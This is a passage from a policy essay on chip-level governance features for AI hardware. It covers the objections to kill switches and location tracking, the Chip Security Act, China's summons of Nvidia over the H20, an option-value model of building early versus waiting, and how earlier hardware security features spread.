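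They therefore want the government to speed up work on verification, and they favour measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never comes. Their full report, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Officials could begin that work without ordering any new chips, and each side would learn before a crisis which tools the other might accept.

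## The case against having the capability at all

Both camps discussed so far want governments to have these features eventually, but other people oppose that entirely. They consider even an unused control dangerous, since hackers can look for a way into it and a later government can decide to use it.

Much of the opponents' argument concerns the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025 and which had not become law by late 2026. The bill would require chipmakers to check where their exported AI chips are and to report suspected smuggling to the Commerce Department. It would not let anyone switch a chip off, but some opponents see it as a step towards that.

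### Kill switches and tracking as security holes

In its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way past a device's normal protections. Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers protect a system with several layers of safeguards so that a second layer stops an attacker who gets through the first, but anyone who gains control of a kill switch can shut down every chip that obeys it. Nvidia calls a switch built into the hardware a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

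Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications strongly but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and Nvidia adds that the existence of government access alone undermined users' confidence.

The company also points out that its GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. This is less relevant because CNAS wants controls only in data-centre AI chips under export control. But a hospital that rents computing from a data centre would lose that service if somebody switched off the chips there.

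Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, extends the objection to features that only report. He argues that any tracking system would become a target, because attackers could fake the signals and the records could reveal where sensitive computers are. Smugglers could send the signals through proxy servers, while honest companies would pay for the system and deal with its false alarms. He would rather governments vet customers better, watch resellers and cloud companies, and work with allies to stop re-exports. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, adds that the weaknesses would also affect allied countries that rely on American technology.

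Hoefer is probably wrong about proxies where the check measures delay, because routing through a proxy only makes the chip look farther away. His point about sensitive records is stronger, because it holds even when every location is correct.

### Dependence on a foreign government

Countries that buy American chips worry that the United States could disable them, and better engineering would not remove that worry. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes tracking combined with remote shutdown as "an enormous transfer of power" to the United States. He quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for chips that would deactivate or limit themselves if they entered an unauthorised area. If Washington decided which areas were authorised, a buyer that fell out with it could lose the use of computers it had paid for.

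Kellerman compares this with the rumours that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, contains a secret kill switch. It has none, but a former US defence official told journalists that the jet relies on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States could cut off. AI chips need updates and spare parts too, so their buyers already depend on American goodwill to some extent. But losing updates would harm buyers much more slowly than a shutdown, leaving them time to find another supplier.

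Finding an alternative supplier would be hard. The European Union wants to raise its share of world chip production from 10% to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that it will reach only 11.7%. China is the more likely alternative. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade body, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking. Another trade group, TechNet, warns about data sovereignty, a country's control over data within its borders.

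These groups represent companies that would have to comply with the bill, and Flynn himself calls allies' existing fears about American technology unfounded. But fears can reduce sales whether or not they are justified, and Nvidia had already faced this problem in China.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, then the most advanced AI chip the company could sell there. The Trump administration had let sales resume about two weeks earlier. TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" and submit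 supporting material, but its statement described no specific flaw in the H20.

CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that Nvidia said its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The longer statement against kill switches followed within days.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) puts the likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan at most (roughly $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia. The bigger threat was a formal security review. The American memory chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

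Within two weeks, by 12 August, the Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025) reports that the regulator told more than a dozen technology companies to halt purchases. The regulator asked Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, among others, to justify their orders, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Questions Tencent, ByteDance on Buying NVIDIA H20* (2025).

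The campaign was probably motivated by industrial policy as well as security. Business Day's *China warns local firms on Nvidia's H20 chips after backdoor claims* (2025) reports that China's industry ministry asked companies why they needed the H20 instead of domestic chips. A year later, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but American export controls also restrict those sales.

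Geopolitechs thinks the regulator stepped in mainly because of American plans to require location checks, which were not yet law. If so, Nvidia lost orders over functions that, by its own account, its chips did not have. This supports the claim that such features frighten buyers. But it also weakens the case for leaving them out, because a foreign government cannot easily confirm that a chip lacks them.

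### Reporting, limiting and disabling

Some governance features could do far more harm than others, though opponents often treat them all alike. A reporting feature, such as a location check or a meter, only sends information, and a person decides how to respond. If it fails or an attacker captures it, the likely result is a leak or a false alarm. A limiting feature reduces what the chip can do, for instance by capping how many other chips it can exchange data with at full speed. A disabling feature stops the chip, as the licensing scheme that cuts a chip to 1% of its performance does in practice.

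The risk that a limit poses to a buyer depends on who can change it. If the maker fixes the limit at the factory, the buyer knows what it is getting, and nobody can threaten to tighten the limit later. An adjustable limit lets an authority make that threat, so a buyer has much the same reason to fear it as a remote shutdown.

Every governance feature adds code and keys that attackers can study, and may put buyers off. Only disabling features and adjustable limits create the danger of a mass shutdown, whether by accident or as blackmail. Other objections apply only to secret functions, which owners have not agreed to and independent experts cannot test. Nvidia tends to merge the shutdown and secrecy objections. It writes that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, which is a sound argument against secrecy but does not apply to the licensing proposals that researchers have published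 for anyone to criticise.

Nvidia's point about hackers also depends on the design. If chips obeyed a shutdown command sent over the internet, a thief who stole the signing key could stop all of them. Offline licensing reduces this risk because a thief with the key could mainly issue extra licences, which would defeat the control but leave the chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out, which would give owners some warning. Offline licensing protects owners less from a government that holds the key, since it can stop the chips by declining to renew their licences.

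### What openness can answer

The bill's supporters reply that a documented function the owner can inspect is not a backdoor. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the bill, describes a location check that makers could add through a software update. The check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, using the same secure channels as attestation, and could not monitor the chip's work or stop it. The chipmaker would hold the records, and secure sites without a network connection could use on-site audits instead.

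The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's concession that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. But it omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's phrase, and a check required by law is not optional in that sense. This difference matters less now that Nvidia requires some foreign cloud providers to use location tracking. Nvidia may also believe the technology works. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports an account from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, who says the company's staff told him privately that they could certainly track its chips but never put it in writing.

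Most of Nvidia's case therefore fails against a documented location check, but the concern about records remains partly valid. The Action Fund says that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but Kellerman notes that the government could easily subpoena the rest of the records. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment, dated 28 June, that would let the Commerce Department require companies to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. An honest data centre could then end up in government records because of a long network fault.

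Openness helps much less with disabling features. Experts can test a published design, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether the chip in its rack matches that design. If it does match, the buyer learns from the documents exactly how a foreign government could switch it off, which does nothing to answer the objection about dependence.

Sharing the licensing keys among several governments would do more to meet the objection that one government could shut down the chips. If a licence needed signatures from any three of five governments, the chips would stop only if at least three refused to sign. By contrast, Aarne and Petrie's idea of pairing security processors from two rival blocs, which lock the device when they disagree, would let either bloc stop it. Even with five key-holders, a country without a key would depend on the decisions of others.

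### From locating chips to licensing them

Supporters of the bill also argue that a feature that only reports is much weaker than one that disables the chip. Opponents reply that governments may not stop at reporting. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* notes that some policy experts warned in 2025 that location checks could lead to more intrusive features.

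The bill itself gives this case some support. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a two-phase version. Chipmakers would have to provide location checks within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip, which the government could make compulsory within two years. By March 2026 the drafters had added a rule that mandatory mechanisms must not affect how chips function, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill. They still kept an assessment of future "enhancements". Flynn objects that the newer draft also raises the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what tasks a chip is running.

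The Action Fund says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring one. Another law could require one, and Foster plans to propose such a law next year. Under that law, operators of advanced processors would need licences, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

None of this proves that location checks cause the later demands, since Foster could have proposed licences without them. But location checks create some pressure to ask for more. As Hoefer points out, a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location is the same in both cases. An official who wants to know which will ask for information about its workload. The checks also rely on the same root of trust and attestation that a licence system needs. Governments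 have put other surveillance tools to new uses, so the concern is reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to put strict legal limits on location checks than to reject them.

### Why absence counts as protection

For people who accept these objections, the long lead time that worries O'Gara and colleagues is a safeguard. If no chip contains a shutdown function, a government that wants one must pass a law, have engineers design the function, and wait for new chips to replace the old ones. This gives buyers, courts and voters years to object. That delay disappears if the function is already in the chips, even switched off.

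On this view, waiting is better than building because not having the capability is what protects people. People who would wait for a crisis might change their minds if early engineering proved cheap and useful, but someone who fears the capability itself would find a cheap, effective off-switch more alarming.

Leaving governance features out of a chip protects its owner only against features that need new circuits. An ordinary software update could add a location check or the firmware off-switch that Petrie and colleagues proposed. Nvidia controls which firmware its chips accept, so a government that could compel Nvidia might get a function added to any chip whose owner installed the update. To prevent this, owners need the legal right and the practical ability to refuse updates.

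People who hold this view could also disagree about research. A published prototype would shorten development, but Ansari estimates that the features would still take four years to spread. That might be acceptable to someone who mainly fears a sudden shutdown, but not to someone who thinks governments will eventually use anything that works. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) has a milder objection. It opposes mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms, which is a reason to test them before Congress requires them.

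Buyers may also be worse off if chips lack reporting features. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a government without location checks must either tolerate smuggling or block sales to whole regions. The Standard reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on advanced chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and some of their neighbours. A Malaysian company might well prefer a chip that reported its location to no chip at all. It is less clear that the company would choose a chip Washington could switch off over a slower Chinese one.

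## A calculation that shows where the positions part

People on every side of this dispute want to keep options open. O'Gara and colleagues want governments to be able to limit AI training later if they have to. Opponents want no government to be able to switch off other people's chips, because that situation would be hard to restore once lost. Economists have studied choices like this for fifty years, mostly using forests and factories as examples.

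### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a planner should decide whether to develop wild land when the planner can delay building but cannot restore the wilderness afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that the common practice of replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages leads planners to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

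Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner who leaves the land alone in the first period can decide again in the second, after learning what development and preservation are worth. If *D* is the later benefit of developed land, *N* the later benefit of preserved land, and E the average over all possible outcomes, then the value of being able to decide later is

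$$E[\max(D, N)] - \max(E[D], E[N])$$

The value of waiting, before counting what building now would earn in the meantime, is never negative. Suppose developing a piece of land is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6 compared with leaving it alone. The average gain is 2, so a planner who had to decide now would build. A planner who waited to learn the outcome would build only in the good case, for an average gain of 5. Waiting is therefore worth 3, and the planner should wait unless building now would earn more than 3 in the meantime.

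Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, apply the same reasoning to firms. A company that builds a factory cannot get its money back if the price of its product falls. Until it builds, it holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building gives up this option, which can be worth a lot. In simulations with reasonable parameter values, McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

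Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should invest once the cost of deferring a project exceeds the value of the information it expects to gain by waiting. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* corrects him, arguing that Dixit and Pindyck's option value also includes a benefit from postponement that exists even without uncertainty.

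A government that waits to require governance features in chips would learn a good deal, including how dangerous AI has become and which rules it wants to enforce. But unlike the planner in the forest example, who can still build after learning the answer, the government could learn that it needs a feature and then have to wait years for it.

### Irreversibility on both sides

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait until the damage is better understood. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act before then. Pindyck cites Charles Kolstad's finding that when both are present, uncertainty can favor either more or less early action.

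In Pindyck's basic model, uncertainty raises the level of damage at which a government should step in. But emissions in that model fall as soon as the government acts. A chip feature would start to work years after the decision, so his result probably overstates the case for delaying one.

Delay can also remove a choice altogether. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a person who delays may wait until nothing like the intended action is possible. This would happen with a chip mandate if manufacturing spread to countries that refuse it.

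Building these features is hard to undo. The development money cannot be recovered, and chips with the new circuits stay in data centres until their owners retire them. A foreign buyer who has moved to a Chinese supplier may not return, and a government rarely gives up a legal power once it has one. A location check in firmware is easier to reverse, since the maker can remove it with another update.

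Sunstein argues in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) that it often makes sense to pay a premium to avoid irreversible losses while new information arrives. Both supporters and opponents of building early could cite him. Supporters would pay for hardware that governments may never use, while opponents would risk being unprepared. Choosing between them requires comparing the size of that expense with the size of that risk.

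### The inequality

The comparison needs seven quantities. The values below were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the need arises | 0.2 |
| *V* | Value of a working feature if it does | Unknown |
| *q* | Chance that a feature built early fits the need and works | 0.5 |
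| *w* | Chance that a crash programme delivers in time | 0.1 |
| *C* | Cost of building early | 1 |
| *K* | Cost of a crash programme | 2 |
| *H* | Expected harm from the capability existing | 3 |

*V* is what the feature adds beyond what the inspectors, satellites and spies that a government would use anyway provide. *H* includes hacking, blackmail, lost sales and misuse by governments, each weighted by how likely it is.

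A government that builds early pays *C* and bears *H* whether or not the need arises. It receives *V* only if the need arises and the feature works. Its expected gain is

$$pqV - C - H$$

A government that waits spends nothing unless the need arises. It then pays *K* for a crash programme, which delivers in time with probability *w*. Its expected gain is

$$p(wV - K)$$

Building early is better when the first expression is larger than the second, which rearranges to

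$$pV(q - w) > C + H - pK$$

The left side is the extra chance of having a working feature when one is needed, multiplied by the value of having it. The right side is the extra cost of building early, after subtracting the cost of the crash programme it makes unnecessary. The *p* in front of *K* reflects the advantage of waiting, which is that a government finds out whether it has a problem before it spends the money.

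With the illustrative values, the inequality becomes 0.08*V* > 3.6, so building early is the better choice if a working feature would be worth more than $45 billion. If the crash programme's chance of success is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the left side falls to 0.02*V* and the break-even value rises to $180 billion. Two people who disagree only about that chance could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a feature worth $100 billion.

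The result is so sensitive because it depends on the gap between *q* and *w*, and changes in any other number matter more when that gap is small. Each additional $1 billion of expected harm raises the break-even value by $12.5 billion if *w* is 0.1, and by $50 billion if *w* is 0.4. If a crash programme were at least as likely to succeed as early work, no value of *V* would justify building early at these costs.

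A more expensive crash programme strengthens the case for building early. *The Scramble*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that makes the case for waiting, notes that the American government provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the pandemic, and argues that even a tiny fraction of this would far exceed everything ever spent on AI verification. One per cent would be $46 billion. With a one-in-five chance that the programme is needed, its expected cost is $9.2 billion, more than double the $4 billion for early building and its harms. Advocates of waiting therefore have to believe that the money would greatly improve the chance of success. If it raised *w* to 0.9, waiting would be the better choice for any feature worth more than $65 billion.

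### Building only a prototype

A government doesn't have to choose between putting a feature into every chip and doing nothing. It could pay for a test chip, let attackers try to break it, and stop there unless a crisis came. Suppose this costs $0.05 billion ($50 million) and raises the crash programme's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. The government pays *K* in a crisis with or without the prototype, so *K* drops out of the comparison, and *H* is zero because no chip in use contains the feature. The prototype is worth building when

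$$p(0.3 - 0.1)V > 0.05$$

which is true for any *V* above $1.25 billion.

That figure is too low, because at a *V* of $1.25 billion a $2 billion crash programme would not be worth running, and a prototype for it would be worthless. If the government would run the programme only when its expected benefit exceeded its cost, the break-even value would be $7.5 billion, which is still only a sixth of the figure for the full feature.

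The prototype costs much less than early building mainly because it avoids *H*, which makes up $3 billion of early building's $4 billion cost. The prototype also weakens the case for putting the feature into chips early, because it gives a crash programme a 0.3 chance of success. Early building is then the better choice only if *V* exceeds about $89 billion, compared with $45 billion without the prototype. If *V* is between $7.5 billion and $89 billion, building the prototype and waiting is the best of the three policies.

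Ansari recommends something close to this. He argues that governments should fund research on features that aren't ready but not write laws that assume they exist, because unenforceable rules damage the regulator's credibility. He would start work now on international standards for chip registries and on specifications for hardware security, so that the institutions are in place when the features arrive. Pindyck makes a similar point about environmental policy, where governments that are unsure can usually begin with limited measures.

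The prototype could still be a bad investment. If *V* were $45 billion, it would have to raise the crash programme's chance of success by only about half a percentage point to pay for itself. But the increase might be smaller than that if the main obstacle were the years needed to replace chips already in use, which a prototype would not shorten.

The prototype might also cause some of the harm. An opponent could argue that a working off-switch in a laboratory makes a law requiring off-switches much more likely. If that added $1 billion of expected harm, the prototype's break-even value would rise to about $26 billion. Prototyping a location check would probably add much less harm than prototyping a licensing system, which is a reason to evaluate them separately.

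*The Scramble* raises a different difficulty, the scarcity of specialists' time. The field has fewer than 100 people, so ten engineers on a test chip would be more than a tenth of the workforce. If they would otherwise be preparing for the first weeks of a crisis, the prototype's budget leaves out the loss of that preparation.

Anyone who puts *V* in the hundreds of billions of dollars should skip the prototype or treat it as a step towards the full feature. At a *V* of $1 trillion, building early would be worth about $96 billion, compared with about $60 billion for the prototype followed by a crash programme.

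### Where each position stands

| | Build early | Wait for a crisis | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a crash programme succeeds (*w*) | Small, because chips take years | Large, because money and staff would multiply | Small, and this is a safeguard |
| Chance that an early feature fits (*q*) | Reasonable, especially if chips can take new rules | Low in the first weeks, when officials distrust new tools | Rarely the main issue |
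| Harm from the capability (*H*) | Real, but good design can limit it | Rarely the main issue | Large, whether or not anyone uses it |
| Value if needed (*V*) | High, because it permits finer rules | Lower at first, because inspectors can do the early work | Doubtful, or outweighed by *H* |

People who would build early and people who would wait disagree mostly about *w*, and probably not much about *p*. *The Scramble* urges readers to be ready soon for a crisis, even though its author sees no sign that one is about to start.

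Opponents who value the long lead time as protection agree with the early builders about *w* but disagree about *H*, so evidence that crash programmes fail would not change their minds. O'Gara and colleagues don't treat *H* as zero either. They warn that carelessly designed features could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and they want rules on who may see the information and act on it.

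The positions are also less uniform than they appear in the table. The prototype calculation fits O'Gara and colleagues' position better than the full inequality does, whereas CNAS's plan needs the larger *V*. An engineer at O'Gara's workshop could therefore be closer to *The Scramble* than to CNAS, even though the engineer and CNAS both favour early work.

People who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone will set *V* so high that *C* and *K* hardly matter, and their result will depend almost entirely on whether *q* is larger than *w*. But they still have to subtract what inspectors could achieve without the feature, which is a lot if Scher and colleagues' treaty would work as designed. An opponent may also set *H* as high as they set *V*, fearing that a government with control over the world's AI chips would never give it up.

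### What the model leaves out

The date of the crisis matters as much as its probability. If it comes next year, neither approach will have a feature ready, so *q* and *w* are both close to zero and early building has only costs. If it comes after ten years of clear warning, a crash programme has time to succeed, so *q* and *w* are again close together. Early building has an advantage between these cases, when a feature started today would be finished in time but one started at the first warning would not. The length of that interval depends on how much warning there is and how fast new chips spread.

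The model also assumes that a government that built early cannot try again. In practice, if its feature turned out to be the wrong one, it could still launch a crash programme, with the same chance of success as a government that had waited. Allowing this lowers the first result only slightly, from $45 billion to about $42 billion. But when *w* is 0.4, the break-even value falls from $180 billion to about $63 billion. The simple inequality therefore understates the case for building early when crash programmes work well, provided that a bad early design doesn't get in the way of its replacement.

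*V* and *p* may depend on whether the feature exists. For example, leaders may be more willing to negotiate if there is a way to check compliance. If building the feature early raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.3, the break-even value would fall from $45 billion to about $28 billion. An opponent could accept this arithmetic and see it as a reason for alarm, because a government with an off-switch might also use it when the need was weak. That would lower the average value of each use and raise *H*.

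A feature might also be useful when there is no crisis. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could spare some countries from new export controls, though they think rolling back existing controls might require extremely high confidence. If such benefits came to $2 billion, they would offset part of *C* and *H*, and the break-even value would fall from $45 billion to $20 billion. These benefits would come mainly from features that report, since few buyers would pay for a chip that the US government could disable.

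The largest omission may be learning, the original subject of option value theory. The model treats *q* as fixed, but *q* should rise as engineers test designs and governments work out which rules they want. Suppose the prototype showed whether the design suited the need, as well as helping a later crash programme. With the prototype already paid for, building the full feature would be worthwhile above about $26 billion if the design was certain to fit, and above $90 billion if it still had an even chance. A government that learned the design did not fit would have lost $50 million but avoided putting it into millions of chips.

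## How long hardware security features have taken to spread

The break-even values depended heavily on *w*, the chance that a crash programme would deliver in time. That chance depends on how long chipmakers take to design a feature and how long the new chips then take to outnumber the old ones. Hardware companies have added security features to mass-market products before, and the time this took is a rough check on the estimates for AI chips.

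### Seven earlier features

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that stores a computer's secret keys. UEFI Secure Boot makes a PC refuse start-up software that lacks a valid signature. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) blocks attacks that divert a running program to the wrong instructions, and Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) catches programs that access memory they are not allowed to use. CHERI, a research design from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, attaches limits to every memory address a program handles. Chip payment cards replace the magnetic stripe, which thieves can copy. The table also includes Nvidia's confidential computing, which supplies attestation.

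| Feature | Specification | First silicon | On by default | Most of the installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module | 2001 | 2002 | 2016 (new Windows PCs) | Late 2010s |
| UEFI Secure Boot | 2011 | 2012 | 2012 (Windows 8 PCs) | Late 2010s |
| Intel CET | 2016 | 2020 | Partly, from 2021 | Not clearly yet |
| Arm MTE | 2018 | 2021 (processor cores), 2023 (usable in a phone) | 2025 (iPhone 17) | Not yet |
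| CHERI | 2014 (work began in 2010) | 2022 (test boards) | No | No |
| Chip payment cards in the US | 1996 | 2010 (first US card) | 2015 | About 2017 |
| Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs | 2022 (announced) | 2022 | No | About 2024 (circuits only) |

Secure Boot is a firmware feature, so its second date is for the first PCs that had it. The dates in the last column are approximate because nobody systematically counts the devices that have these features.

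Companies that meant to sell a feature usually took one to five years to go from specification to product. It then took much longer for most people to have the feature, and longer still for them to use it. The table probably makes hardware features as a group look more successful than they were, since it leaves out failures such as the Clipper chip and Intel's SGX, which Intel dropped from its newer consumer processors.

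### Where the years went

American banks could have issued chip cards in the 1990s, as some European banks did. But shops would have had to buy new terminals, while the banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards. The cards and terminals were also of little use without each other, so neither banks nor shops gained much by adopting them first.

Visa ended the deadlock in 2011 by announcing that it would change who paid for fraud. From October 2015, a shop that could not read chip cards would generally bear the loss if a thief paid with a counterfeit copy of one. Other card networks adopted similar rules. No law required shops to switch, but by about the end of 2017 most American storefronts accepted chip cards, roughly 20 years after the specification and six years after Visa's announcement. Fuel stations took longer because replacing a pump's card reader was expensive, and the networks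 postponed the stations' deadline twice, finally to 2021.

Microsoft played a similar role for PCs by requiring machines with its Windows 8 certification to have Secure Boot switched on. PC makers wanted the certification, so Secure Boot became the normal setting on new PCs about a year after the relevant version of the standard came out. Microsoft did not require the TPM at first, and it took about 15 years to become normal. Business customers used it for disk encryption, but many home users had no reason to care whether their computer had one. Microsoft began requiring it in new PC models in 2016 and for Windows 11 in 2021.

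Even Microsoft could not quickly change the PCs that people already owned. The number of PCs in use hardly grows, so a new hardware feature spreads only as people replace old machines. If PCs last six years and owners replace them at an even rate, a feature built into every new PC takes three years to reach half of the PCs in use.

Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) shows how long software support can take. Its main part, the shadow stack, is a protected second copy of the addresses a program will return to. The processor stops the program if the two copies differ. Intel published the specification in 2016 and sold the first processors with it in 2020. Operating system developers then had to add support for managing the extra copy, and application developers had to check that their programs still worked. Linux did not support the shadow stack for ordinary programs until 2023.

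Memory tagging had the same problem, and it also uses about 3% of a device's memory to store the tags. Arm sells designs to many chipmakers, the chipmakers sell chips to phone makers, and most phone makers use Google's operating system, so no single company could turn the feature on for everyone. Google offered it to developers on the Pixel 8 in 2023. Apple turned on a stronger version by default on the iPhone 17 in 2025, which it could do because it designs the processor, the operating system and the developer tools. Even so, Apple said the work took about five years.

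CHERI has had the hardest time spreading because its full benefit requires both new processors and recompiled software. Chipmakers and software companies each have little reason to invest before the other does. The British government helped pay for Arm's Morello test boards, which shipped in 2022, 12 years after the research began.

AI chips are more like the iPhone than like other Arm-based phones, because Nvidia designs the chip, signs the firmware and writes most of the software that programs use to reach it. Google has similar control over the AI chips it designs for its own data centres. A meter or a location check also requires little from the people who write AI models, so governance features might avoid most of the delay that CET and CHERI faced.

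Weak demand is a bigger obstacle. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said it is "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to trade performance for security. Fixing a flaw can also delay a product's release. The paper reports that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Companies whose chips sell out without a governance feature have little reason to risk a delay by adding one.

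Nvidia's confidential computing had buyers, and its circuits spread quickly because Nvidia put them in every H100, though owners still have to switch the feature on. Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through validation, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic products. It passed at Level 2 of four, which mainly requires that tampering leave visible evidence. A feature meant to withstand a hostile owner would need stronger protection, and probably a longer validation.

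### Estimates for AI chips

Most later writers use figures from a January 2024 CNAS report. In it, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip companies could adequately secure on-chip mechanisms with as little as 18 months of technical work, and at most four years. Ansari attributes to the same report an estimate of four more years for the mechanisms to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

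The development estimate is the judgement of Aarne and two colleagues, who looked at what existing chips could already do. They thought that moderate effort would close most of the gaps and that protection against tampering would be the hard part. CET took four years to go from specification to silicon, the top of their range, so the range is plausible for a company that has already decided to build the feature. But their estimate starts when leading companies are already working on the feature, so it leaves out the longest delays in the table, which came from the time it took to persuade someone to begin or to switch the feature on.

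Aarne has since helped revise it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading AI chip designs might take one to four years. They call this estimate rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, though some sources say a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout.

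Petrie and Aarne replace the round figure of four years for the spread with a measurement by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found that an older generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. This brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work. The upper end is almost the same as before, but the lower end is nearly two years shorter.

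*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, on a forecasting blog, is more pessimistic about the strongest designs. It reads CNAS as allowing four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips and subtracts about one year for progress since 2024, though its author is quite uncertain about that reduction. CNAS's own summary gives a single range of 18 months to four years for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing together, so readers can come away with very different timelines for the protection a treaty between rivals might need.

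| Estimate | Years to develop | Years to spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with the spread that Ansari attributes to it | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 |
| Petrie and Aarne, new circuits | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, fully tamper-proof | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-evident and retrofitted | Not separated | Not separated | 3–8 |

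These estimates are not independent, because all of them either draw on CNAS's work or share an author with it. Ansari repeated the CNAS figures unchanged in April 2026, more than two years later. Nobody has tested the development figure by building the features.

For chips already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in a replacement for a part that sits beside the AI chip, such as the network card that connects it to other servers. An outside company might be able to make this part without the chip designer's help, but the owner could detach it more easily than circuits inside the chip.

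Petrie and Aarne wanted their design ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. They think developers may still be using those data centres and their chips well after 2030. Meeting that date would have required chipmakers to start almost at once, but the work has slowed. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but it found no active FlexHEG projects when it was published.

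### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

A new feature can spread through AI chips faster than Secure Boot spread through PCs because the stock of AI chips is growing so quickly. New chips soon outnumber the old ones, even if all the old ones stay in use.

Suppose every new chip carries the feature from some date onwards, and the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the total is *g*ᵗ times what it was at the start. The old chips still provide at most the original amount, so their share of the total is

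$$\frac{1}{g^t}$$

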